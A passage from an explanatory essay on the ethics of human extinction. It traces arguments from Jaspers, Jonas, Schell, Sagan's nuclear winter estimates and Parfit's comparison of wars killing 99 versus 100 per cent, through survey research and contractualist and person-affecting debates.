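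His case therefore rests on the unborn and the dead as well as the living, and it partly resembles Knutzen's concern for unfinished work. Anders doubted that morality, which tells people how to treat one another, could establish that there ought to be human beings, and he did not claim to have proved it himself. His main subject was a failure of imagination. People can build far more than they can picture, and someone who grieves for one death can't grieve a billion times as much for a billion. Russell and Einstein had addressed the same difficulty by asking readers to think of their own grandchildren, whereas Anders wanted people to train their imaginations until they could feel the larger loss.

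### Extinction or tyranny

Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher whose wife was Jewish and who had lived through the Nazi period in Heidelberg, did not accept that survival came before everything. In *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* (1958; in English, *The Future of Mankind*), he warned that totalitarian rule could destroy the freedom that makes life worth living, just as the bomb could destroy human life itself. In an extreme case, he thought, a free people might be right to risk extinction rather than submit to totalitarianism.

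Jaspers thought that a humanity that had permanently lost its freedom would have lost most of what is valuable in human life. Compton, if Buck quoted him correctly, took the opposite side. So did Russell, who publicly said in the late 1950s that he would prefer a communist victory to the end of the human race, because tyrannies change and fall, while extinction is permanent. His *Has Man a Future?* (1961) has a chapter called "Liberty or Death?". Anders also attacked Jaspers for treating the loss of freedom and extinction as equal dangers.

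Much of this dispute depends on the factual question of how long totalitarian rule can last. If it could last for ever, Jaspers's pairing of it with extinction is close to the view of Bostrom, who puts a permanent global regime that blocks further progress in the same class as extinction. If it usually ends within a few generations, Russell's argument is very strong, even for someone who values freedom as highly as Jaspers did. The Soviet Union collapsed 33 years after Jaspers published his book, which gives Russell some support. But a regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals, so the Soviet case is limited evidence of how long such a regime would last.

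Jaspers's position would have been fair to the people who bore the risk only if they had agreed to it, and they could not all have agreed. The citizens of a free country may decide to risk their own lives for liberty. But a nuclear war on the scale that Russell and Einstein feared would also have killed people in countries outside the conflict, and prevented the births of people who might have preferred an unfree life to none.

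### Jonas's imperative

Hans Jonas, who like Anders had studied under Martin Heidegger, made this last point central. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; in English, *The Imperative of Responsibility*), he argued that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate, because earlier moralists could take humanity's survival for granted. He proposed a new imperative to act so that the effects of your actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He held that individuals may risk their own lives but not the existence of humanity, even for a large benefit to everyone now living.

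Jonas modelled the wording on Kant but admitted that the argument was different, because someone can prefer a splendid present to a long future without contradicting themselves. He held that the duty is owed to the idea of humanity, not to future people, since nobody who is never conceived has a right to be born. Living things have purposes, he argued, and a world with purposes in it is better than one without. He also argued that human beings are the only creatures able to take responsibility, so their first responsibility is to ensure that such creatures continue to exist. His example of something whose mere existence places others under an obligation was a newborn baby.

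Jonas's argument rests more plainly on the worth of humanity itself than any of the earlier arguments do. Its weakest part is the step from nature's purposes to human duties. Sade had also appealed to nature, but he concluded that it wanted humans gone. Jonas offers little else to support the imperative if one doubts that purposes are good in themselves, though his prohibition on gambling with other people's existence has some force without that premise.

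The word "genuine" also matters because Jonas worried less about a sudden war than about slow damage from technologies that people welcome, including the genetic redesign of human beings. He would have seen some altered descendants as part of the danger, even though Bostrom would count their survival as humanity's survival.

### Why they had no way to compare harms

These writers would have been little help to someone choosing in the 1960s between eradicating smallpox, which was killing around two million people a year, and slightly reducing the chance of a war that would end humanity. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how much each programme would change the chances, and a view of how many ordinary deaths would be as bad as extinction. Russell and Einstein offered neither. They wanted governments to renounce war, and for that it was enough that extinction was possible and that nobody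 wanted it.

Anders thought such comparisons were a mistake. He argued that a means has to be smaller than the end it serves, and that the bomb would destroy any end someone used it for. Jaspers did compare extinction with another evil, but he did not believe anyone could calculate the answer in advance.

Jonas came closest to offering a rule for decisions. He advised giving more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success, and he forbade any gamble that put humanity's existence at risk. But this prohibition gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of extinction, because the choice then depends on which risk is greater. In 1979, keeping nuclear weapons might have led to an accidental war, while disarmament by one side might have tempted the other to start one.

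Military strategists had a method for comparing nuclear wars. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead to 160 million, and how long the economy would take to recover from each, up to a century for the worst. He argued that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others and that planners should care about the difference. His list did not include extinction, from which there is no recovery, or count the people who would never be born.

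Sidgwick's theory, in which future lives count as much as present ones, could have supplied one, but none of these writers used it. They also had little reason to separate the two losses, because the war they feared would end humanity by killing everyone, and the deaths alone were reason enough to prevent it. In Sidgwick's example of universal celibacy, humanity ended without anyone being killed.

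## Schell, Sagan and Parfit separate extinction from mass death, 1982–1984

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) asked readers to imagine two disasters. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a still-habitable Earth, and their descendants may one day restore the population to its former size. In the second, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everybody but does them no other harm. Schell wrote that in this case "not one life would have been shortened by a single day", yet the species would die.

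### The second death

Each disaster involves only one of the two losses. Nobody dies early in the sterilisation case, so if it is terrible, early death can't be the reason. Schell called the loss of future generations the "second death", the death of mankind. He thought that killing everyone alive would be an unimaginable loss, and that the cancellation of all future generations would be "in a sense even huger". He suggested that people tend to miss this second loss because nuclear extinction would bring both at once and they recoil at the first.

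Sidgwick's case of universal celibacy had the same structure, except that his celibates chose to have no children. Schell's victims had no choice. Many of them wanted children, and the last of them will grow old with nobody young to look after them. The sterilisation case therefore separates extinction from killing but not from every harm to people who already exist, and a reader who finds it dreadful may be reacting partly to those harms.

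Schell saw that it was hard to say who the victims of the second death would be. The unborn are "not yet persons", he wrote, and he asked what court could try the crime of cancelling them. He answered with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world", meaning the institutions, cities, arts and sciences that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. One person's death doesn't harm this world, but extinction would end it. Schell also borrowed Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, and said that the living now had to protect the partners' existence as well as their achievements.

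Schell also argued that we cannot measure the worth of humanity by any of our usual standards, because usefulness, justice and even the common good all presuppose that there are people. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the second death, extinction, is a larger loss than the deaths of individuals, since that remark compares the two. He granted in *The Fate of the Earth* that, as an episode in the history of life, human extinction might be no greater a setback than the extinction of the dinosaurs, but said that it seems immense to us, who see it from within human life.

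### A fraction of infinity

Schell conceded that there were good reasons to think extinction unlikely. There might be no nuclear war, or the two sides might hold back some of their weapons. The damage to the ozone layer and the climate might be moderate, or the living world might withstand severe damage. But he argued that the stake was, "humanly speaking, infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity", and concluded that the possibility of extinction and the certainty of it are morally the same.

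If extinction would be infinitely bad, then any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss. But a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a trillion are then equally bad, so a government that reduced the risk from the first to the second would have achieved nothing. A three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the air, Compton's figure, would have been as intolerable as a certainty.

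Schell pointed out in his book that even if the world destroyed all its nuclear weapons and the factories that make them, people would still know the physics and could rebuild everything within a few decades. Disarmament would therefore leave some risk of extinction. By his infinity argument, the disarmed world would be exactly as bad a gamble as the armed one, but he plainly did not believe that, since he wanted governments to give up the weapons.

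His conclusion could be defended by giving the prevention of extinction absolute priority, without multiplying anything. A government would choose whichever policy made extinction least likely, and would consider other goods only to break ties. A one-in-ten risk would then again count as worse than a one-in-a-trillion risk. But the government would have to give up any amount of health, freedom or prosperity for the slightest reduction in the risk.

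The other way is to treat the stake as finite. Schell offered infinity only as a "mathematical analogy", and the Earth will not be habitable forever, so only a finite number of people could live on it. With a finite stake, halving the probability halves the expected loss. Very small chances of very large losses still cause problems, as later critics of such calculations complained, but policies can at least be compared. A year after Schell's book, Carl Sagan gave a finite figure for the stake.

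### The nuclear winter findings

Sagan had a new reason to think that a nuclear war could kill everyone. On 31 October 1983, he and his colleagues Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack announced that such a war might darken and freeze much of the planet. Their paper appeared in *Science* that December, but Sagan had already described the findings in the popular magazine *Parade*, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

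Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained in *Foreign Affairs* how nuclear war could cool the Earth's surface. Bombs that explode over cities start huge fires, which send up black, oily smoke. Bombs that explode at ground level, as in attacks on missile silos, throw fine dust even higher. The soot and dust absorb sunlight, so the upper air warms while the ground becomes dark and cold. Warm air above cold air suppresses the mixing that normally helps bring the particles down. When the particles settle, extra ultraviolet light reaches the ground through a damaged ozone layer.

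The five scientists calculated the effects of several dozen possible wars. In their main case, 10,400 explosions with a combined yield of 5,000 megatons cut average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere to a few per cent of normal. They were most surprised by a much smaller war, in which 1,000 explosions totalling 100 megatons set fire to the centres of 100 cities. This war would use less than one per cent of the world's arsenals and still cool the northern continents by roughly the difference between an ice age and the present. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C and caused killing frosts the following summer. Atmospheric bomb tests had produced no such cooling because they were spread over many years and took place over deserts, coral atolls and other places where they started no fires.

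Sagan acknowledged that the model was crude. It was one-dimensional, so it followed particles up and down but did not spread them around the globe. He reported preliminary estimates that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, to perhaps 30°C instead of 40°C.

Cold, darkness and radiation would have destroyed most northern farming, so starvation would have killed far more people than the bombs did directly. In a companion paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, Ehrlich and colleagues (1983) wrote that the extinction of the human species "cannot be excluded", though they did not claim it was likely. Sagan thought farming might at first continue in Argentina, Australia and South Africa if the effects on the Southern Hemisphere proved small.

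Models that included winds and oceans soon gave much milder results. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, judged a global apocalypse of the kind first described to be vanishingly unlikely. More recent models give worse results again, mainly because they show soot staying in the stratosphere for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, though more than a billion would still survive under that estimate.

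All these results depend on how much of a modern city would burn, how high the soot would rise and how fast rain would remove it. The committee behind the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at each of these steps. It also pointed out that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now possess. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee ran no models and did not estimate what each war would do to people, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

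The evidence therefore suggests that famine could kill most of humanity but leave survivors. *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an essay on the Federation of American Scientists website, predicts that a full-scale war would kill most people but says it is debatable whether it could kill everyone. If the extra loss in extinction is as large as Schell thought, the most important question about a nuclear war is whether the survivors would last and rebuild, and climate models alone are not enough to answer it.

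### Five hundred trillion people

Sagan argued that counting only the people killed in a nuclear war conceals what is at stake. By that count, a war that kills everyone is "only a matter of one order of magnitude", or about ten times, worse than one that kills several hundred million people. Sagan thought the difference was much greater, and that if a number was required, it should include the people who would never be born.

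Sagan assumed that the population would stay at nearly five billion, its size at the time, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, and 100,000 × 5 billion is 500 trillion people. A war that kills 500 million people kills one-millionth of that number, so Sagan concluded that the stakes were "one million times greater" for extinction than for the more modest nuclear wars.

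Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Assumption | Future people | Multiple of a war that kills 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan's figures | 500 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| Population of one billion | 100 trillion | 200,000 |
| Humanity lasts one million years | 50 trillion | 100,000 |
| Humanity lasts one billion years | 50 quadrillion | 100,000,000 |
| A 1 per cent chance of extinction every century | about 500 billion | about 1,000 |

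The assumption about duration is the weakest. Sagan took it from other species, which had no nuclear weapons to shorten their survival and no telescopes or medicine to prolong it, so it could be far too long or far too short for humans. The last row of the table shows the result if humanity survives the present danger but faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each later century. Humanity would then last about 10,000 years on average, and the multiple would fall from a million to a thousand. Sagan's figure therefore depends on people avoiding nuclear war, and every other fatal mistake, for an extremely long time.

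Even so, his multiple changes how one should interpret the nuclear winter evidence. Suppose a war is certain to kill 500 million people and has one chance in a million of killing everyone. On Sagan's figures, the expected number of people never born is also 500 million, so the chance of extinction matters as much as the expected deaths. Ehrlich and colleagues had said only that they couldn't exclude extinction, but that was reason for alarm to someone who accepts this calculation.

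Sagan's sum also counts a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person killed in the war. He gave no argument for this and did not rely on it alone. He listed, without giving figures, other measures of the loss, including human learning and art, the long evolution of life on Earth, and the meaning of our ancestors' lives, since they had helped to build a future for their descendants.

### Parfit's three outcomes

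The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the argument that most later writers start from, in only a page or two at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. He then asked whether the step from peace to 99 per cent or the step from 99 to 100 per cent makes the greater difference.

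He expected most people to pick the first step. In 1984 it would have meant more than 4.7 billion deaths, while the second would have added fewer than 50 million. He himself believed that the second difference was "very much greater". With its unstated steps filled in, the passage that Bostrom quotes amounts to this:

1. Peace is better than a war that kills 99 per cent, which is better than a war that kills everyone.
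2. After a war that killed 99 per cent, the survivors would recover and rebuild civilisation.
3. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.
4. So a war that killed everyone would prevent nearly all of civilised history, and a war that killed 99 per cent would not.
5. Losing the rest of that history would be far worse than the deaths of 99 per cent of the people now alive.
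6. Therefore the step from 99 to 100 per cent makes a much greater difference than the step from peace to 99 per cent.

Parfit illustrated the third premise by comparing this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

The second premise does more work than it seems to. Let *D* be the badness of killing everyone now alive, *F* the value of the future that extinction would prevent, and *r* the chance that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. To keep things simple, suppose that peace would secure the future for certain. Then the two differences are:

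- from peace to 99 per cent: 0.99*D* + (1 − *r*)*F*
- from 99 to 100 per cent: 0.01*D* + *rF*

If *F* is enormous compared with *D*, the second difference is greater whenever the chance of recovery is above about one half. It is very much greater only if recovery is close to certain. At a 90 per cent chance, the second difference is at most nine times the first, and for it to be 99 times as great, the chance must be 99 per cent. A longer future doesn't raise these limits, because it also increases what is lost if the survivors fail to recover. Parfit gave no argument for recovery in this passage, and Haldane had thought that the survivors of a collapse might never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A reader who shares Haldane's doubt could accept everything Parfit believed about the value of the future and still conclude that the first difference is greater.

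Parfit offered two grounds for the fifth premise and attributed them to two groups. Classical utilitarians would say that extinction prevents a vast amount of happiness, and he cited Sidgwick's remark about the greatest of conceivable crimes. This ground fits Sagan's arithmetic, since twice as many happy people would mean twice the loss. But it depends on counting the happiness of people who might never exist, which person-affecting theorists refuse to do.

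Other people think the mere sum of happiness has little value, and care more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be so bad because the highest achievements are probably still to come. Parfit's favourite example was his own subject, non-religious ethics. He thought that few people had ever worked on it, so it was at an early stage and might have further to go than any other field.

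Someone who rejects the total view can accept this second ground, which is close to Knutzen's concern for unfinished work. But it makes the size of the loss harder to estimate. Ten times as many centuries need not contain ten times as many great discoveries, and the argument is much weaker if the best work is already behind us. It also requires believing that future science, art and justice matter more than the lives of several billion people, and many who would regret the end of humanity would not accept that.

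The philosopher Jeff McMahan soon applied the value of future generations to the old debate over whether it was better to be "red" or dead. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, he objected that both sides usually compared nuclear war with Soviet domination only for their own country, leaving out foreigners and people not yet born. He argued that counting those people makes nuclear war so much worse than Soviet domination that reducing the risk of war can justify a somewhat higher risk of domination. He concluded that it would be better for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on conventional defence than to continue with deterrence as it then stood, though he allowed that a very small nuclear arsenal might be better than either.

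This supplied the comparison between harms that Jaspers and Russell had lacked. But McMahan's conclusion also depends on the factual claim that disarmament by one side would reduce the chance of nuclear war without increasing the chance of Soviet domination by a much larger amount. The value of future generations has no bearing on whether that claim is true, and the strategists who defended deterrence denied it.

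### Do most people disagree with Parfit?

Parfit had only guessed how most people would answer his question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put it to members of the public. They replaced his wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most participants ranked the absence of a catastrophe as the best of the three outcomes and the death of everyone as the worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the best and middle outcomes or between the middle and worst.

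Other groups saw altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe struck the world's zebras. In another, close to Schell's second case, 80 or 100 per cent of people became sterile and nobody died. A third group answered the original question with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility that survivors would recover. In the last version, humanity was certain to recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe and to enjoy a very long future, free of war and crime and "better than today in every conceivable way".

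The table shows the percentage of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order who sided with Parfit. The last column is for people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through a newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and through related online groups.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential-risk supporters (71) |
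|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 46.6% | 28.8% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3% | 39.5% | not asked | not asked |
| Assured good future | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

Most people disagree with Parfit, as he said they would. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because strong feelings for the victims make people focus on the deaths, and partly because people forget about the long term. The British results fit both explanations. The share who agreed with Parfit nearly doubled when the victims were zebras or when nobody died, and more than doubled when participants were reminded about the future.

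The sterilisation result is less secure than the others, because the rise from 18.8 to 28.8 per cent in the American sample was not statistically significant. Most people in both countries still thought the first step worse even when the catastrophe killed no one. They may have been thinking of the billions of people who would be unable to have children, a harm that remains in Schell's case.

Forgetfulness can't be the whole explanation either. After an explicit reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit. Some may have doubted that the future would be good. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction worse. The survey's participants were also lukewarm about a premise of the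 total view, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence.

The last version promises both that the future will be good and that the survivors will recover, while the reminder says only that they could recover. Either promise could help explain the large majorities for Parfit. Some participants may have changed their answer because they no longer doubted that the survivors would recover. Such doubts are a good reason to disagree with Parfit, as the algebra above shows. An experiment that promised recovery to a future no better than the present would help to separate the two effects.

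Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit, and they suggest that careful thought may lead people to his view. The correlation was modest, and people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways. The existential-risk supporters had presumably thought about the question more than the other participants, but they had also chosen a cause that makes most sense if Parfit is right.

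*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of surveys, which did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In these, 69 per cent of an American sample and 70 per cent of a Chinese one thought extinction within the next century or so would be bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. From a list of reasons why it would be bad, American participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The loss of progress is close to Parfit's second ground, so philosophers are not the only people who think extinction would destroy more than the lives of its victims.

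Schell would have put preventing extinction first if there were any chance of it. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it deserved to come first, the median answer was 30 per cent. The median estimate of the actual chance was 5 per cent. In the same research, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but a different group ranked it sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

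The researchers tried to change people's priorities by teaching them to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, most participants could do the exercises, but they ranked extinction no higher against other issues than an untrained group did. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the untrained group.

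## Whom human extinction would wrong: the debate since Parfit

Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, mainly because of the future it would prevent. Much of that future consists of the lives of people who would then never exist, and on the person-affecting view their absence does not make the outcome worse. If that view is right, an extinction that was painless and suited everyone alive would wrong nobody.

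The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined such a case. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) retells it with numbers. Everyone now alive can take a pill that makes them as well off as possible but also infertile. It raises most people's well-being from 8 to 10, but if nobody took it, a great many later people would live at level 10. Unlike Schell's sterilised population, who lost the children they wanted, everyone in Glover's case gains. Roberts finds it hard to believe that people could be so content as the last generation, but grants it for the sake of argument. Anyone who still thinks it would be worse if everybody took the pill has to explain why without appealing to harm to the people who take it.

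Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as a person might fear dying but not being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths that going extinct involves. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, and on pro-extinctionist views, it would be better than continuing to exist. Torres holds an equivalence view. People who hold such a view have no objection to Glover's pill, but those with a further-loss view have to explain what else is lost.

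### Narveson, the asymmetry and the non-identity problem

Narveson first defended the view that creating happy people is morally neutral in the late 1960s. Roberts illustrates it with a third child she could have had but didn't. The child would have been happy, and its existence would have made nobody else worse off. On Narveson's view, she did nothing wrong, because there is no child who went without that happiness. If each couple may decide not to have children, all of them may, and Narveson accepted that people have no duty to keep the species going.

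Now suppose the child would have had a disease that made its whole life miserable. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to have that child. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for the view that a child's expected misery is a reason not to have it, but a child's expected happiness is not a reason to have it. Narveson explains the difference by arguing that a miserable child, if born, will have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never born will not.

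Even the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy children needs a qualification. The problem appears in three outcomes that are identical for everyone now alive. In A there is no extra child, in B there is an extra child at level 5, and in C the same child lives at level 8. If adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good, then B and C are each as good as A, and so as good as each other. But C is better than B for the child and worse for nobody. The philosopher John Broome used this kind of comparison against Narveson's neutrality. Roberts therefore defends only a restricted neutrality, which holds that adding a happy child leaves the world no worse if no available outcome would have been better for that child. On this view, B is worse than both A and C when C is available.

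Narveson's defence relies on the principle that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Parfit's non-identity problem, which concerns choices that change who will exist, challenges this principle. Häyry (2024), in *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Her actual child can't complain, since he would not have existed if she had waited, yet many people think she should have waited.

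But someone can believe both that the girl should have waited and that she had no duty to have a child at any age. Like the case of the depleted resources, the example leaves open whether a world without people would be worse.

### What the living would lose

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepts that never existing wrongs nobody, and argues that extinction could be wrong for only two reasons: the pain or early death of existing people, and their psychological trauma. She works within T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, where an objection to a moral principle must come from an individual with something at stake and can't appeal to impersonal values. The disappearance of rational life and civilisation is therefore not a valid objection.

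This second limit excludes the people who would never be born. If a principle permits people not to create someone, and they don't, that person never exists to bear a burden from it. Finneron-Burns adds that existence is not itself an interest but "a necessary requirement in order to have interests" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek 2019, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*). She also warns that if possible people could object to not existing, ordinary activities would become wrong, because nearly everything we do affects who is later born.

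Under her theory, any extinction that involves killing people or sterilising them against their will is wrong, but extinction through Glover's pill is not if everybody takes it freely. Anyone who thinks this would still be a disaster will find the theory incomplete. A contractualist could accept the result and say that people are horrified by the case because they imagine a last generation that is lonely and afraid.

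Samuel Scheffler thinks that the living would lose more from extinction than Finneron-Burns's two reasons suggest. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but everyone knows that no one will live after them. Scheffler expects that many people would fall into apathy or despair. A cancer researcher whose cure might be decades away would have little reason to continue the work, and he suspects that art, scholarship and even ordinary pleasures would lose much of their appeal. Since people value their lives despite knowing that they will die, he infers that in this respect the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own.

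New Statesman (2020) presents Scheffler's proposal as a way out of a dilemma about the environment. It is hard to say that we violate future people's rights, but an appeal to general benevolence doesn't match the urgency many people feel. Scheffler instead bases the case for protecting future generations on what people alive today care about.

Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, had already argued against the idea that our lives would be pointless without future generations. Trisel thinks people can judge their efforts by reasonable standards, which don't require a lasting effect. By such a standard, a nurse who relieves a patient's pain tonight has done something worthwhile even if no one is alive in 200 years. Scheffler might reply that many things people value, such as a research programme or a religious tradition, do need successors. That is plausible for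 these examples, but less so for friendship or music.

Scheffler's argument also covers a shorter future than Parfit's. Most people know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but they carry on with their work. They seem to need confidence that people will follow them for a good while, not for a billion years. In Glover's case, the people who take the pill also feel no despair. Scheffler could object only by saying that they have lost something valuable without noticing, which Trisel would dispute.

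### Does the timing matter?

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter whether humanity ends sooner or later. Humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the only question is when. Later extinction would mean more generations, but Lenman doesn't think the number of human beings matters in itself. If having 10 billion people alive at once is no better in itself than having 5 billion, it is hard to see why 200 generations should be better than 100. He also denies that human history has a natural plot that an early end would cut short.

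A defender of the total view rejects the claim about numbers, but Knutzen offers a different answer. Bennett's idea of unfinished business requires only that some worthwhile endeavours are under way and need more time, not that all of history form a story. One can therefore share Lenman's doubts about numbers and still think that extinction next century would come too soon, though this reason would weaken if those endeavours were ever finished.

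Lenman thinks people have good reasons to want humanity to continue, but he finds them in the concerns of particular generations. People want successors who will remember them and value their work, just as many people want children. He doesn't think this wish should override everything else. If a couple had a child knowing it would suffer terribly, their wish would have become pathological, and a whole generation could make the same mistake.

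On this account, every generation has a reason not to be the last, even though an observer outside history would have no reason to prefer that extinction come later. The position is coherent but hard to use for comparing policies. It supports avoiding extinction in the next century, because we and our children would mind, but gives little reason to spend money now on preventing extinction in the year 10,000, because the generation that would mind is too remote to share our projects.

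### Obligations to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that causing human extinction could wrong people who are already dead. They consider a case in which everyone alive agrees to bring about extinction, and they set aside any claims of the unborn. They argue that the decision would still wrong earlier generations who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

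Schell and Anders had also appealed to the dead, but Kaczmarek and Beard give the idea a more definite basis because their claim is about a debt for particular sacrifices. We recognise something like this in ordinary life. If a woman works herself to exhaustion so that her grandchildren can keep the family farm, they seem to owe her some consideration when they decide whether to destroy it.

But they may not owe her a promise to farm for ever. Many past sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. The people who died fighting Nazi Germany, for example, did so mostly for their contemporaries and the next few generations, who benefited. Other ancestors made sacrifices for empires or religions that their descendants were right to abandon. The argument also depends on the disputed assumption that we can wrong the dead. Even if we owe them something, the obligation would have to be very strong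 to require people to have children they don't want.

### Claims of people who never live

In their earlier paper, Beard and Kaczmarek challenge the objection more directly. They think a contractualist can give some weight to the people who would never be born. One way is to treat never existing as equivalent to living a life at welfare level zero, so that anyone who misses out on a happy life is worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this because every possible person would then have a strong complaint against whatever prevented their birth. Almost every principle changes who will exist, so contractualists would have to reject nearly all of them.

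They prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, published in 2017 after his death. Parfit held that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. A woman's happy life is good for her, although there is no level of well-being she would have had if she had never existed. He proposed a "wide" person-affecting principle, under which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less.

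Beard and Kaczmarek apply this to Finneron-Burns's argument. They object that she equates failing to take someone's interests into account with imposing burdens, when people also have an interest in benefits. They also argue that the relevant complaint comes from the outcome in which the person exists and is glad to be alive, so nobody has to speak for a non-existent person. Against her claim that existence is not an interest, they point out that a life of unrelieved agony would be against the interests of the person who lived it. They take the interest to concern the kind of life a person would have, and see no reason to count it only when that life would be bad.

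Beard and Kaczmarek give existing people's claims priority over claims to come into existence, because otherwise nearly everything would be wrong. This helps with everyday choices but doesn't settle how strong a claim to come into existence is. Scanlon's contractualism creates a further difficulty, because it compares individuals' objections one at a time. If each possible person has only a weak claim, a trillion such claims may together count for no more than one. The argument could therefore show that extinction wrongs people who never live, but fail to support Sagan's view that the size of the loss depends on how many of them there are. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that they can't force contractualists to change their minds, and they accept that a version of the theory in which possible people have no claims is one of several legitimate ones.

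Jeff McMahan defends a stronger conclusion in a 2024 paper that Roberts examines. He believes that extinction would be the worst outcome that is practically possible, and wants to explain why. He concludes from Glover's pill that the explanation has to mention the people who would have had good lives. On Roberts's reconstruction, McMahan claims that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and not just as contributors to a total, that they matter even if they never exist, and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it.

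Roberts agrees with all three but says McMahan must also show that when people miss out on a benefit by never existing, this counts against the world in which they never exist. She suggests that it does not. Under what she calls the loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it.

This would explain the asymmetry. A miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, so its suffering counts against that world. A child who would have been happy but is never born loses out only in a world where it doesn't exist, so its loss doesn't count. McMahan argues that if both children matter, we should treat the two cases alike. Roberts replies that people can matter equally without all their possible losses mattering. She points out that parents must treat their children well but had no duty to have them.

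She adds an example about kittens. If you are holding a kitten and leave it to suffer, you don't make up for that by breeding a happy one, and she thinks breeding 20 wouldn't help either. This shows that a loss to an existing animal should have priority, which Beard and Kaczmarek also accept for people, but not that the missing kittens count for nothing. Roberts answers that anyone who gives them a smaller weight should say how small. That is a fair request, but moral theories often require people to weigh things without giving an exact ratio.

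In McMahan's other argument, we could populate a distant planet with a very large number of people, most with good lives (+10) and a much smaller number with bad lives (−10). If the bad lives count against creating this population and the good lives do not count in favour, creating it seems wrong. McMahan thinks we would instead be required to populate the planet.

Roberts agrees that it would be permissible, but explains this without adding up the good lives. Each possible inhabitant would have a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. Parents may take such a gamble on behalf of a child they already have if doing nothing would leave the child at level zero. She thinks we may likewise take it for each future inhabitant.

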